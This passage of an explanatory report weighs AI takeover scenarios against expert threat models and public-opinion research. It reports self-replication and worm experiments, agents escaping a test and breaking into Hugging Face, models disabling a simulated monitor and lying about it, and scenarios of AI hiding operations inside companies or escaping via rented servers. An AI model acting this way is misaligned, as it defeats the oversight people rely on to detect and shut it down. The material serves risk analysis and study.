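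Ortutay writes that a takeover could mean attacks on power grids and water systems. But an attacker who held millions of home routers would still need a separate way into each control system.

### Why an AI can't copy itself into every device

In *Terminator 3* (2003), the heroes set out to destroy Skynet's central computer and learn that there isn't one. The program has spread to millions of ordinary machines in offices and homes, so nobody can shut it down. Many later stories use the same idea, and it seems plausible because computer viruses do spread this way.

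A large AI model is much bigger than a virus, though. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would transfer it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. That is slow for a virus but fast enough for a takeover, so copying the model isn't the main difficulty.

The model has to be in fast memory to run at a useful speed. Companies run large models on accelerators, which are chips built for this work. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory. The model needs eight of them, because seven hold only 987 gigabytes, which is slightly too little. Eight hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves room for some working data. A home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold 1.6% of the model if it ran nothing else.

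The home computer might have a disk large enough for the whole file, and it could read the weights from the disk piece by piece. At 5 gigabytes per second, one pass through the file would take 200 seconds and produce about one token (a word or part of a word). Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so they would be faster, but still far too slow for an agent that has to write and correct long programs.

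Hijacked computers could also share the work. It would take 63 machines with 16 gigabytes each to hold the model, and every token would pass through all of them in turn. With a delay of 30 milliseconds between machines, a token would take almost two seconds and a 1,000-token answer about half an hour. If one owner closed a laptop, generation would stop unless another machine held the same piece of the model. Petals, a volunteer project that started in 2022, ran a large open-weight model across several computers at about one token per second, but those computers had good graphics processors and their owners had agreed to lend them.

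Suitable hosts are therefore the bottleneck. The film also skips an early step, which is getting access to the model's weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model normally can't read its own weights, but that an agent with access to the file where they are stored could copy it and start a new instance. If the model is open-weight, the agent can download the file. A closed model's weights are kept on guarded servers, and stealing them may be harder than any later step.

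A copied file does nothing until other software runs it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) therefore defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working copy on another machine without human supervision. The copy must include the weights, the application code and the software environment they run in.

### Why it doesn't need a giant data centre

Some experts go too far in dismissing the threat. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the takeover scenario was "completely unrealistic" because today's most capable models "require massive data centers just to run them".

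Companies need huge data centres to train new models and to serve millions of customers at once, but running one copy of a model takes much less hardware. The eight accelerators in the example fit in one server, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars. The leading companies don't publish the size of their best models, and some may be much larger than one trillion weights. But even a model of five trillion weights would need only 36 such accelerators, and a modern rack can hold 72.

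Thickstun also said that very little computing equipment in the world can host these systems. That is true compared with 20 billion connected devices, but the absolute amount is quite large, because companies have bought millions of accelerators. If two million of them were in servers of eight, there would be 250,000 possible hosts for the trillion-weight model. Most accelerators belong to companies that closely monitor what runs on them, because an idle or stolen hour costs money.

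Smaller models can run on many more computers. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on the graphics card of an expensive gaming computer. It would be worse at hacking than the largest models, so an AI system would have to give up some hacking ability to spread beyond the few computers that can run a strong model.

Thickstun would take the fear more seriously if there were theoretical evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems. Experimental evidence had already appeared in May, when *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) reported tests in which models broke into other computers, copied their own weights there and started working replicas. A replica could then attack the next computer, and the researchers followed such chains across three targets, each with a different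 kind of weakness. One of the models ran on a single A100, an accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

The researchers also tested two closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each tried to install an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on the target rather than a copy of itself, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. At one byte per weight, Qwen's 122 billion weights would fit on one 141-gigabyte accelerator. The results show that a model can carry out the whole sequence when researchers provide targets with known kinds of weakness, but not how often it would find such targets on the real internet while defenders tried to stop it.

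A second experiment comes closer to a botnet. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each target. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and this one ran the model on machines it had already hijacked. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it was tested in fifteen week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended.

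The laboratory network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers did not try to make the worm hard to detect. Ordinary defences, such as fixing flaws, cancelling stolen passwords and dividing a network into separate parts, would still stop it from spreading. A badly run real network, however, may not be very different from the laboratory's.

The worm also didn't need to run a model on every machine. A hijacked computer with a suitable processor can run the model for machines that lack such a processor. A camera can't run a large model, but it can still be hijacked, because it only has to run a program like Mirai and the agents that direct it can be somewhere else.

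If one server with eight accelerators ran 100 agents, and each agent took over one device an hour, the server would control 72,000 devices after 30 days. Ten servers would control 720,000, more than Mirai at its peak. These rates are invented for illustration. Real agents would run out of easy targets, lose devices to updates and attract attention, though they might also be much faster at the start. Mirai, a simple program, took over almost as many devices in its first day as the hypothetical server would in a month, so an attacker hardly needs AI to take over badly protected devices.

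### What security specialists disagree about

Dhamani told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the idea would become reality. This is a fair objection to Amodei's sentence, which gives a starting point and a result but almost none of the steps between them.

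Others told Sabin that the danger was already here. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, said persistent swarms "can actually cause many billions in damage today", and that they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, argued that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

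Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "take over". Dhamani is talking about control of the whole network and Madduluri about damage, so both could be right. All four people work for companies that sell security products, so commercial interest doesn't explain the disagreement.

Opinions differ on how much the internet's variety protects it. Its networks vary, but billions of people use the same few operating systems, browsers and messaging apps. Sabin cites researchers at the company Calif, who used AI to help build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. More than a billion people use WeChat. People directed that work, and one app isn't the internet, but a worm of this kind can easily spread across thousands of different networks.

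Shared software suppliers are another weak point. Franzen, citing Reuters, writes that in May 2026 OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a site from which programmers download Ruby code. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there. According to 凤凰网, RubyGems had not confirmed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. If the researchers are right, agents have already attacked the kind of supplier Madduluri had in mind, although the damage was nowhere near billions of dollars.

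The most specific objection is about running costs. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its operator little once the devices are infected, while a swarm needs models and computing power all the time. Lee called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The company that runs a commercial model can watch the swarm's activity and cut it off, and if the swarm uses an open-weight model instead, someone has to pay for the computers.

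Cost and the possibility that a commercial service will refuse requests both limit an AI-driven worm, but neither limit is very strong. At a rental price of $3 an hour per accelerator, eight accelerators cost about $17,000 a month, which a criminal group could cover with one modest ransom. Guan and colleagues' worm avoided both limits by running its model on stolen computing power and using no commercial service that could refuse its requests. However, it could run the model only where it found suitable processors, so a worm that steals computing power avoids the cost but faces a shortage of hosts.

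This scenario also requires open-weight models that are good enough at hacking. Sabin cites Anthropic's head of threat intelligence as saying that some attackers switched to open-weight models after running into Claude's safeguards. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to soon match the hacking ability of its own July models. If OpenAI is right, the companies' power to cut off customers will matter less for this scenario each year.

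Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the SentinelOne researcher who called such warnings "sci-fi", described the July incident to Ortutay as negligence, not a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security of the test computers was "extremely lax". Sabin adds that, for the test, OpenAI had turned off its safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

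These points explain why the agents got out, but they are less reassuring about what the agents did next, which OpenAI itself describes as "dangerous actions that no human directed". An agent that breaks into another company to improve its test score does the same harm whether or not anyone calls it rogue. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so better security at OpenAI would only partly answer his concern. The critics have a stronger case when they doubt that a break-in at one company is much evidence that an AI system could take control of the whole internet.

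### Can someone unplug it?

In July, OpenAI was ideally placed to switch its agents off because they ran on its own computers, but it was slow to notice what they were doing. An internal team saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. An alert exposed the agents on July 19, eight days after they had broken into Hugging Face's servers.

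Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, described a harder case to Ortutay. An AI system trying to get around its rules could contact a cloud computing company and arrange to run on rented machines, which OpenAI would not control. The system would pay for the service itself, or "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there". It could then spread by hacking more machines or by finding money, for example in Bitcoin, and Aguirre concluded that "they can't unplug you".

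The argument is correct that an AI system could use rented computing without needing a body, a secret data centre or millions of home computers. A customer can rent a suitable server within minutes. But a closed model would first have to get its weights out of the company or run a weaker open model instead. The system would also have to open an account, pass any identity checks and keep paying, or else hide in someone else's account without making the bill look strange.

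Aguirre's conclusion also goes a little too far. OpenAI couldn't unplug the copy, but the cloud company could, as soon as it knew which account to close. However, that company might not know anything was wrong. If there were copies at 50 providers in 20 countries, someone would have to find them all and persuade every provider to act at about the same time, before the remaining copies could make new ones.

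In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, one of the most damaging botnets of the time, and later removed its program from infected computers. The takedown was worth doing because it gave potential victims almost ten months of relief, but the people who knew how to rebuild the botnet were still free, and Emotet was back by November. If a copy of an AI system survived a similar takedown, it might be able to rebuild the botnet itself.

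Turning off the internet is sometimes proposed as a last resort. Governments have cut off whole countries, as Egypt's did in 2011, usually by ordering a small number of network operators to disconnect. No one has the authority to do this worldwide. A worldwide shutdown would also stop payments, hospital systems and the updates needed to repair infected machines, and losing the connection wouldn't by itself stop a model already running on a server.

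Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the July incident, suggests in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026) that misaligned agents could instead start by taking over the AI company itself. They would keep a hidden operation running on its computers, draw newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of how it develops future models. This route avoids the shortage of hosts because the company would keep paying for the accelerators and electricity the agents use.

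In late August 2026, Cotra expected leading agents to be able to set up such a hidden operation within about six months. She presented the later steps, up to a takeover, as plausible rather than likely within that time. Her account is a forecast, like Amodei's, but she explains more about how one step would lead to the next. Her account also suggests looking for a hidden operation inside the companies that own the best hosts. Those companies could still shut it down there, provided that their monitoring worked and they believed the results.

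### Evidence since September

Amodei doesn't appear to have answered the technical criticism or explained in more detail how a swarm would take over the internet. Reporters continued to cover the question. On September 27, Duprey's *Dario Amodei Warned Rogue AI Bots Could Seize the 'Entire Internet.'* (2026), published on an investment site, suggested that OpenAI "may be proving him right". CBS News published *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) the next day.

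Duprey's reason was that OpenAI was notifying dozens of organisations about incidents involving its agents. If the number is accurate, the July break-in was part of a wider problem, which supports Amodei's view that the industry shouldn't treat it as one company's failure. The number isn't evidence of a botnet, because it doesn't show that agents had kept control of outside machines and could still give them orders.

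The British and American warnings of November and December describe people using AI agents to attack more targets, not agents that have escaped and are spreading by themselves. *Self-Replicating Language Models*, from November, tests a different form of replication, in which a model writes the program that trains its offspring. Most of its models have between 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, at most about a millionth the size of the model in the copying example.

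Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months means between March and September 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong. It will be hard to judge even then, because he didn't say how many machines the swarm would have to control, or for how long.

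## Which dangers do expert threat models put first?

The best-known expert assessments of AI risk sort dangers mostly by who or what causes the harm, and none has a separate category for stolen launch codes, a robot army or a takeover of the internet. Their lists overlap a good deal, but experts agree less about which danger comes first, partly because some count the harm already done and others consider the worst possible outcome.

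### How the assessments order the risks

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, compares five areas of risk by evidence and severity. It finds the strongest evidence for fraud, cyberattacks and other crime. False content and failures in critical systems such as hospitals and energy are also already causing harm, while effects on jobs and education build up slowly. The evidence for catastrophic risks, including loss of control, comes mainly from tests and expert opinion, but the report recommends safeguards against them before deployment because the consequences could be severe and hard to reverse. It excludes military uses, so it doesn't assess nuclear command or armed drones.

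Some of the evidence of current harm comes from news stories. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Reporting biases affect these totals, so greater press interest in AI could raise the count without any rise in harm.

Bengio and colleagues do not rank the risks they cover. They focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, and they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which their 2025 edition included. They narrowed the scope to complement other reviews, not because they found those harms unimportant.

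One of those other reviews is the preliminary report of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. It has a wider scope that includes human rights, democracy and child safety (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) released it on July 1 with a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Rudaw (2026), a Kurdish news outlet, reported the panel's finding that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. This finding describes a lack of proof and does not predict that people will lose control. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

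AI companies publish their own lists of dangers in safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. In that year's versions, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind covered all of these areas and added manipulation and misalignment. The frameworks that mention nuclear weapons are concerned that a model could help someone build one, not that it could launch an existing one.

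The frameworks list severe harms that a developer can test a model for before release. If a model reaches a set level of capability, the developer is supposed to add safeguards. The frameworks leave out everyday fraud, which doesn't fit this scheme, although it is near the top of the World Internet Conference's list.

Surveys rank the dangers differently again. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. These answers are now three years old, and most of the researchers have no special knowledge of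 viruses or power grids.

### Cyberattack and biological weapons

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the two kinds of misuse that companies test for most. In both cases, threat modelers start with people who already want to do harm, then ask which step used to stop them and whether AI makes that step easier.

Someone attacking a computer system has to choose a target, find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, get in and stay in. AI is especially good at finding flaws and writing code. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. They also cite a November 2025 report in which an AI company described an intrusion where AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in only for critical decisions.

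As of February 2026, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete real-world attack by itself. That changed five months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Defenders can use the same skills, but a hospital or power company needs reliable software, while an attacker can tolerate a tool that fails half the time. Defenders also have no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools.

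There are far too few real cases of biological weapons use to learn from, so researchers run "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with the internet alone. Researchers use harmless stand-in tasks because the real ones could break national laws or international treaties. Early studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

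Those results concern knowledge, but an attacker would also need equipment, controlled materials and the ability to carry out the work. Some experts think most beginners would still fail for lack of these. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps beginners or makes trained people more efficient.

AI companies added safeguards before anyone had settled whether their models could help someone build a bioweapon. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. OpenAI took similar precautions and said it lacked "definitive evidence". A headline announcing that a company had "found" its model could help build a bioweapon would be wrong, because the company had only been unable to rule that out.

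Much of the protection has little to do with AI models. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks. Better ventilation and broad antiviral drugs would help against natural epidemics too. Safeguards on chatbots leave a gap, because scientists also use many specialised AI tools for biology. In a survey of 375 such tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

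### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, an AI system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and the opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on what people connect the system to and permit it to do. An agent that can rent servers, for example, has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

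Training can produce a harmful tendency by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to reach a location rather than collect the coin, but its training score would have been the same either way. In another experiment, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate.

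Tests have also produced more alarming behaviour. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. The instruction probably influenced the result, but people also give agents forceful instructions at work.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, mainly because they failed at long tasks and could not reliably keep themselves running. Since then Palisade Research has shown models copying themselves between computers, and OpenAI's agents have escaped a test. Both events involved abilities that Bengio and colleagues had considered rudimentary, though neither put AI systems permanently beyond human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from July, devotes a section to assessing loss-of-control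 risk.

The most contested condition is the harmful tendency. A common argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so capable AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that being useful isn't enough to make something worth seeking by any means. Thorstad would find money useful for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the law. To predict a catastrophe, the argument has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad examines the leading informal arguments and a well-known mathematical one, and finds that none shows this.

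That is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a takeover certain. Thorstad is less convincing on how today's models behave. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do as an agent with a task to finish. The argument for danger also doesn't require most AI systems to be dangerous, since one badly misaligned system might be enough if companies ran it everywhere. Someone making that case would still have to explain why people and other AI systems couldn't stop it.

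### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they no longer determine the outcome. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called one version "gradual disempowerment".

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises how people would lose influence to AI. Companies would replace workers, then managers, because AI does the job better. AI-generated material would come to dominate culture. Governments would run more and more of their business through AI and become efficient, but citizens would have less and less say. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need would fade. In a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, smaller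 harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society can no longer absorb a shock.

Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to the sociology of these accounts. The usual technical objections to AI stories don't apply, because the accounts involve no break-in or weapon. Both scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People in them slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in real life they strike, vote, protest and change their minds. Jedlička adds that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, just as a bank can fail because customers believe it will.

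The objection seems right about the early stages but may be weaker later, because strikes and tax revolts work when employers need labour and governments need revenue, and the scenario describes the loss of that bargaining power. No one knows which of the two processes would be faster.

Evidence exists only for small effects near the beginning of a process that could end with a state ignoring its citizens. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. These students did better in practice, but after losing the tutor they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. People can evidently lose a skill, or fail to learn it, by relying on a machine.

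### RAND's extinction study

Most of these assessments concern disasters that many people would survive. In a 2025 study, RAND researchers instead looked for a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They hypothesized that nobody could describe such a scenario, so a single clear example would have refuted the hypothesis. They examined nuclear war, which they expected to leave survivors, as well as pathogens and climate change.

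Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a pathogen killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Vermeer's team at RAND thought that a deliberate attack could be deadlier than any natural plague, but the attacker would also have to reach isolated communities, which would shut themselves off. RAND couldn't determine whether such an attack was a likely extinction risk and wrote, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, "we cannot rule out the possibility".

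Ordinary global warming did not qualify, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would leave people nowhere on Earth to live. RAND called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but acknowledged that AI's role was unclear.

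Vermeer notes that this amount is less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year. The comparison makes the job sound easier than it is, because plastics manufacturers don't have to hide their production. In 2018 scientists found from air measurements that somebody was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. RAND's scenario requires more than 10,000 times that annual amount. A secret stockpile would be harder to detect in the air, but somebody would still have to build the factories and tanks, buy the raw materials and explain them to inspectors.

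RAND concluded that an AI system would need all four of these things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The last requirement rules out many film plots, because an AI system that killed power station staff early would soon lose its electricity. Vermeer still thinks someone could build an AI system that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety.

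Anyone who cites the study as proof that AI can't wipe out humanity has misread it. The researchers dismissed one of the three dangers as a cause of extinction. They could not rule out another, and they thought the third might refute their hypothesis.

### Would an AI system need a quick method?

Critics of the study reply that it tested the wrong thing, because an AI system that had already won control would have no need to kill everyone quickly. Conquerors rarely exterminate a population. They show enough strength to make resistance look hopeless, and can then do as they like for as long as they stay in power. The critics cite the Netherlands in May 1940, when German bombing killed around 1,000 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population, and the Dutch army surrendered the next day.

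This point about RAND's method is correct. The number of survivors after a sudden attack is a poor guide to what a ruler could do over a century. Control would also make RAND's fourth requirement easier to meet, because people could keep running the power stations while the AI system prepared to replace them. RAND did consider combined attacks, such as a pathogen followed by nuclear strikes on the survivors, but these are still attempts to kill people directly. Most people would also call a permanent loss of human control a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

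The Dutch example helps the critics less than it first appears to. The bombing of Rotterdam worked as a threat because the German army threatening to destroy other cities had already invaded the country. An AI system would need some equivalent, and "had already won control" leaves out how the system gained that control, which is the part of the story that most needs explaining. In 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* criticized the general lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophic threat.

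RAND's calculations are useful evidence against stories of sudden extermination, but the critics have shown that they can't rule out a slower route to extinction. Neither side has estimated how likely an AI system is to gain control. Experiments on deception, self-copying and escape from tests address that question more directly than calculations about warheads or gases.

### The dispute over "diamondoid bacteria"

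Experts argue about exotic weapons too. In a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI system far more intelligent than humans might kill everyone. Like Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the example starts with emailed laboratory orders and a human helper who mixes the materials. The mixture would form microscopic factories, which would build "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines of diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and air. These would spread around the world, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment.

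The idea of diamond-like molecular machines comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who developed it in *Nanosystems* (1992). Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that no device could pick up and place atoms one by one, as such machines seemed to require. He said its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat for the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that his designs didn't use such fingers, and that living cells already build things with molecular machines. Smalley replied that those machines work in water and don't make diamond. In 2006 a review by the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict what this kind of manufacturing might achieve.

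A physicist who writes as titotal looked into Yudkowsky's version in 2023 and traced the term "diamondoid bacteria" to Yudkowsky himself, not to the scientific literature. A very small group of people had researched building diamond structures atom by atom, mostly through computer simulations. Nobody had used the method to build a working machine part, let alone a machine that could copy itself and fly.

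Yudkowsky's defenders can say that the example was only an illustration and that a superintelligent system would find something better, but without a specific proposal, critics have nothing to check. Bacteria prove that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but they have had billions of years to spread and still face food shortages, predators and immune systems.

The main disagreement is about how far intelligence can replace experiments. Yudkowsky's story depends on an AI system designing several new technologies that work almost immediately. Bengio and colleagues report that the proteins AI designs often fail to work as intended, so scientists have to test them in a laboratory, although AI still speeds up the research as a whole. A much more capable system would presumably need fewer tests, but nobody has shown that it would need none, and tests take time, equipment and usually people.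 The scenario fails as an account of a known route to disaster, but the threat models for engineered disease and misaligned agents don't depend on it.

### Popular scenarios and expert models

The table pairs each of eight popular scenarios with the nearest expert threat model. The bottleneck is the hardest obstacle to causing the harm in the expert version. The measures in the last column would reduce the risk but not remove it.

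| Popular scenario | Actor in the expert model | Access route | Main bottleneck | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals the launch codes | Leaders who act on a false alarm or bad advice | Warning and advice software that the military installs | Officials who doubt the machine and have time to check | Independent sensors, more time to decide |
| Drones or robots rebel | Armed forces that rely on faulty software | Commanders who switch the weapons on | Human decisions to deploy them | Realistic tests, limits on where and how long weapons operate |
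| One break-in blacks out the country | Criminals or states using AI agents | Office networks and exposed controllers | Knowledge of the equipment at many different sites | Separate networks, prompt repairs, staff who can work by hand |
| AI copies itself into every device | Escaped agents, or people who direct them | Stolen passwords, software flaws, rented servers | Computers that can run a strong model | Monitoring of large servers, protection of shared software |
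| AI creates a plague | People who use AI for advice | Chatbots, biological design tools and a laboratory | Materials, equipment and practical skill | Screening of DNA orders, safeguards on models, outbreak surveillance |
| A machine wakes up and turns on humanity | A misaligned agent, conscious or not | Permissions that its developer or users give it | Long, complex work without discovery | Narrow permissions, independent monitoring, tests for deception |
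| Machines seize power overnight | Companies and governments that hand over decisions | Ordinary use at work and in public services | Public resistance | Human authority over major decisions, ways to reverse automation |
| Nanomachines kill everyone at once | A superintelligent system; experts dispute the whole model | Laboratory orders and human helpers | Technology that nobody has built | Checks on laboratory orders, control of advanced AI systems |

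## Do films and headlines change what people fear and want done?

In October 2026 the Associated Press asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, about AI. Theusch mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. But Theusch worried most that self-driving trucks would take over the work, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). People can take the film fairly seriously and still be more afraid of losing a job.

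Experiments, interviews and surveys have mostly found that films and headlines have small or indirect effects on what people fear and want done. Many critics of AI stories assume the effect is much stronger.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

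Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about harms that AI already causes, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between the groups.

In the first experiment, participants then judged only whether AI was capable of causing each harm. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up likelihood and seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be if it happened. They used all three measures in the last experiment.

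The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. With 69 registered hypotheses, three or four results would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The last column shows which results remained significant after correcting for this.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
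| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | No, but very close |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

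The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The change was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, which is 7% of the scale's range.

The experiments gave little support to the distraction hypothesis, which predicts that extinction headlines lower people's ratings of immediate harm. Only one of those ratings fell, in the second experiment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones.

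This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or false information. It is weaker evidence about attention in general, because people using a rating scale can rate all their worries higher at once. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time, so governments could still be distracted even if individual readers are not.

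The experiments also measured how a single short reading affected people's stated opinions. Years of headlines might have a larger effect, or people might get used to them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article tests the distraction hypothesis only on the ratings. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effect may have come simply from being reminded of AI.

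A longer exposure may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But the audience had chosen to attend, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in Grace and colleagues' survey, though the questions differed. The study doesn't show how a talk would affect people with no interest in the subject, or whether the change lasted.

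### Science fiction and "killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of scaring the public with science fiction. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, pointed out on the blog Duck of Minerva that this accusation makes sense only if the phrase makes people more afraid. Carpenter tested this in a YouGov survey and found no such effect.

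Carpenter and a colleague, Kevin Young, then ran a fuller experiment, which they published in 2018 as *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* and summarised for Good Authority, a political science website. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so they had the films in mind, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers.

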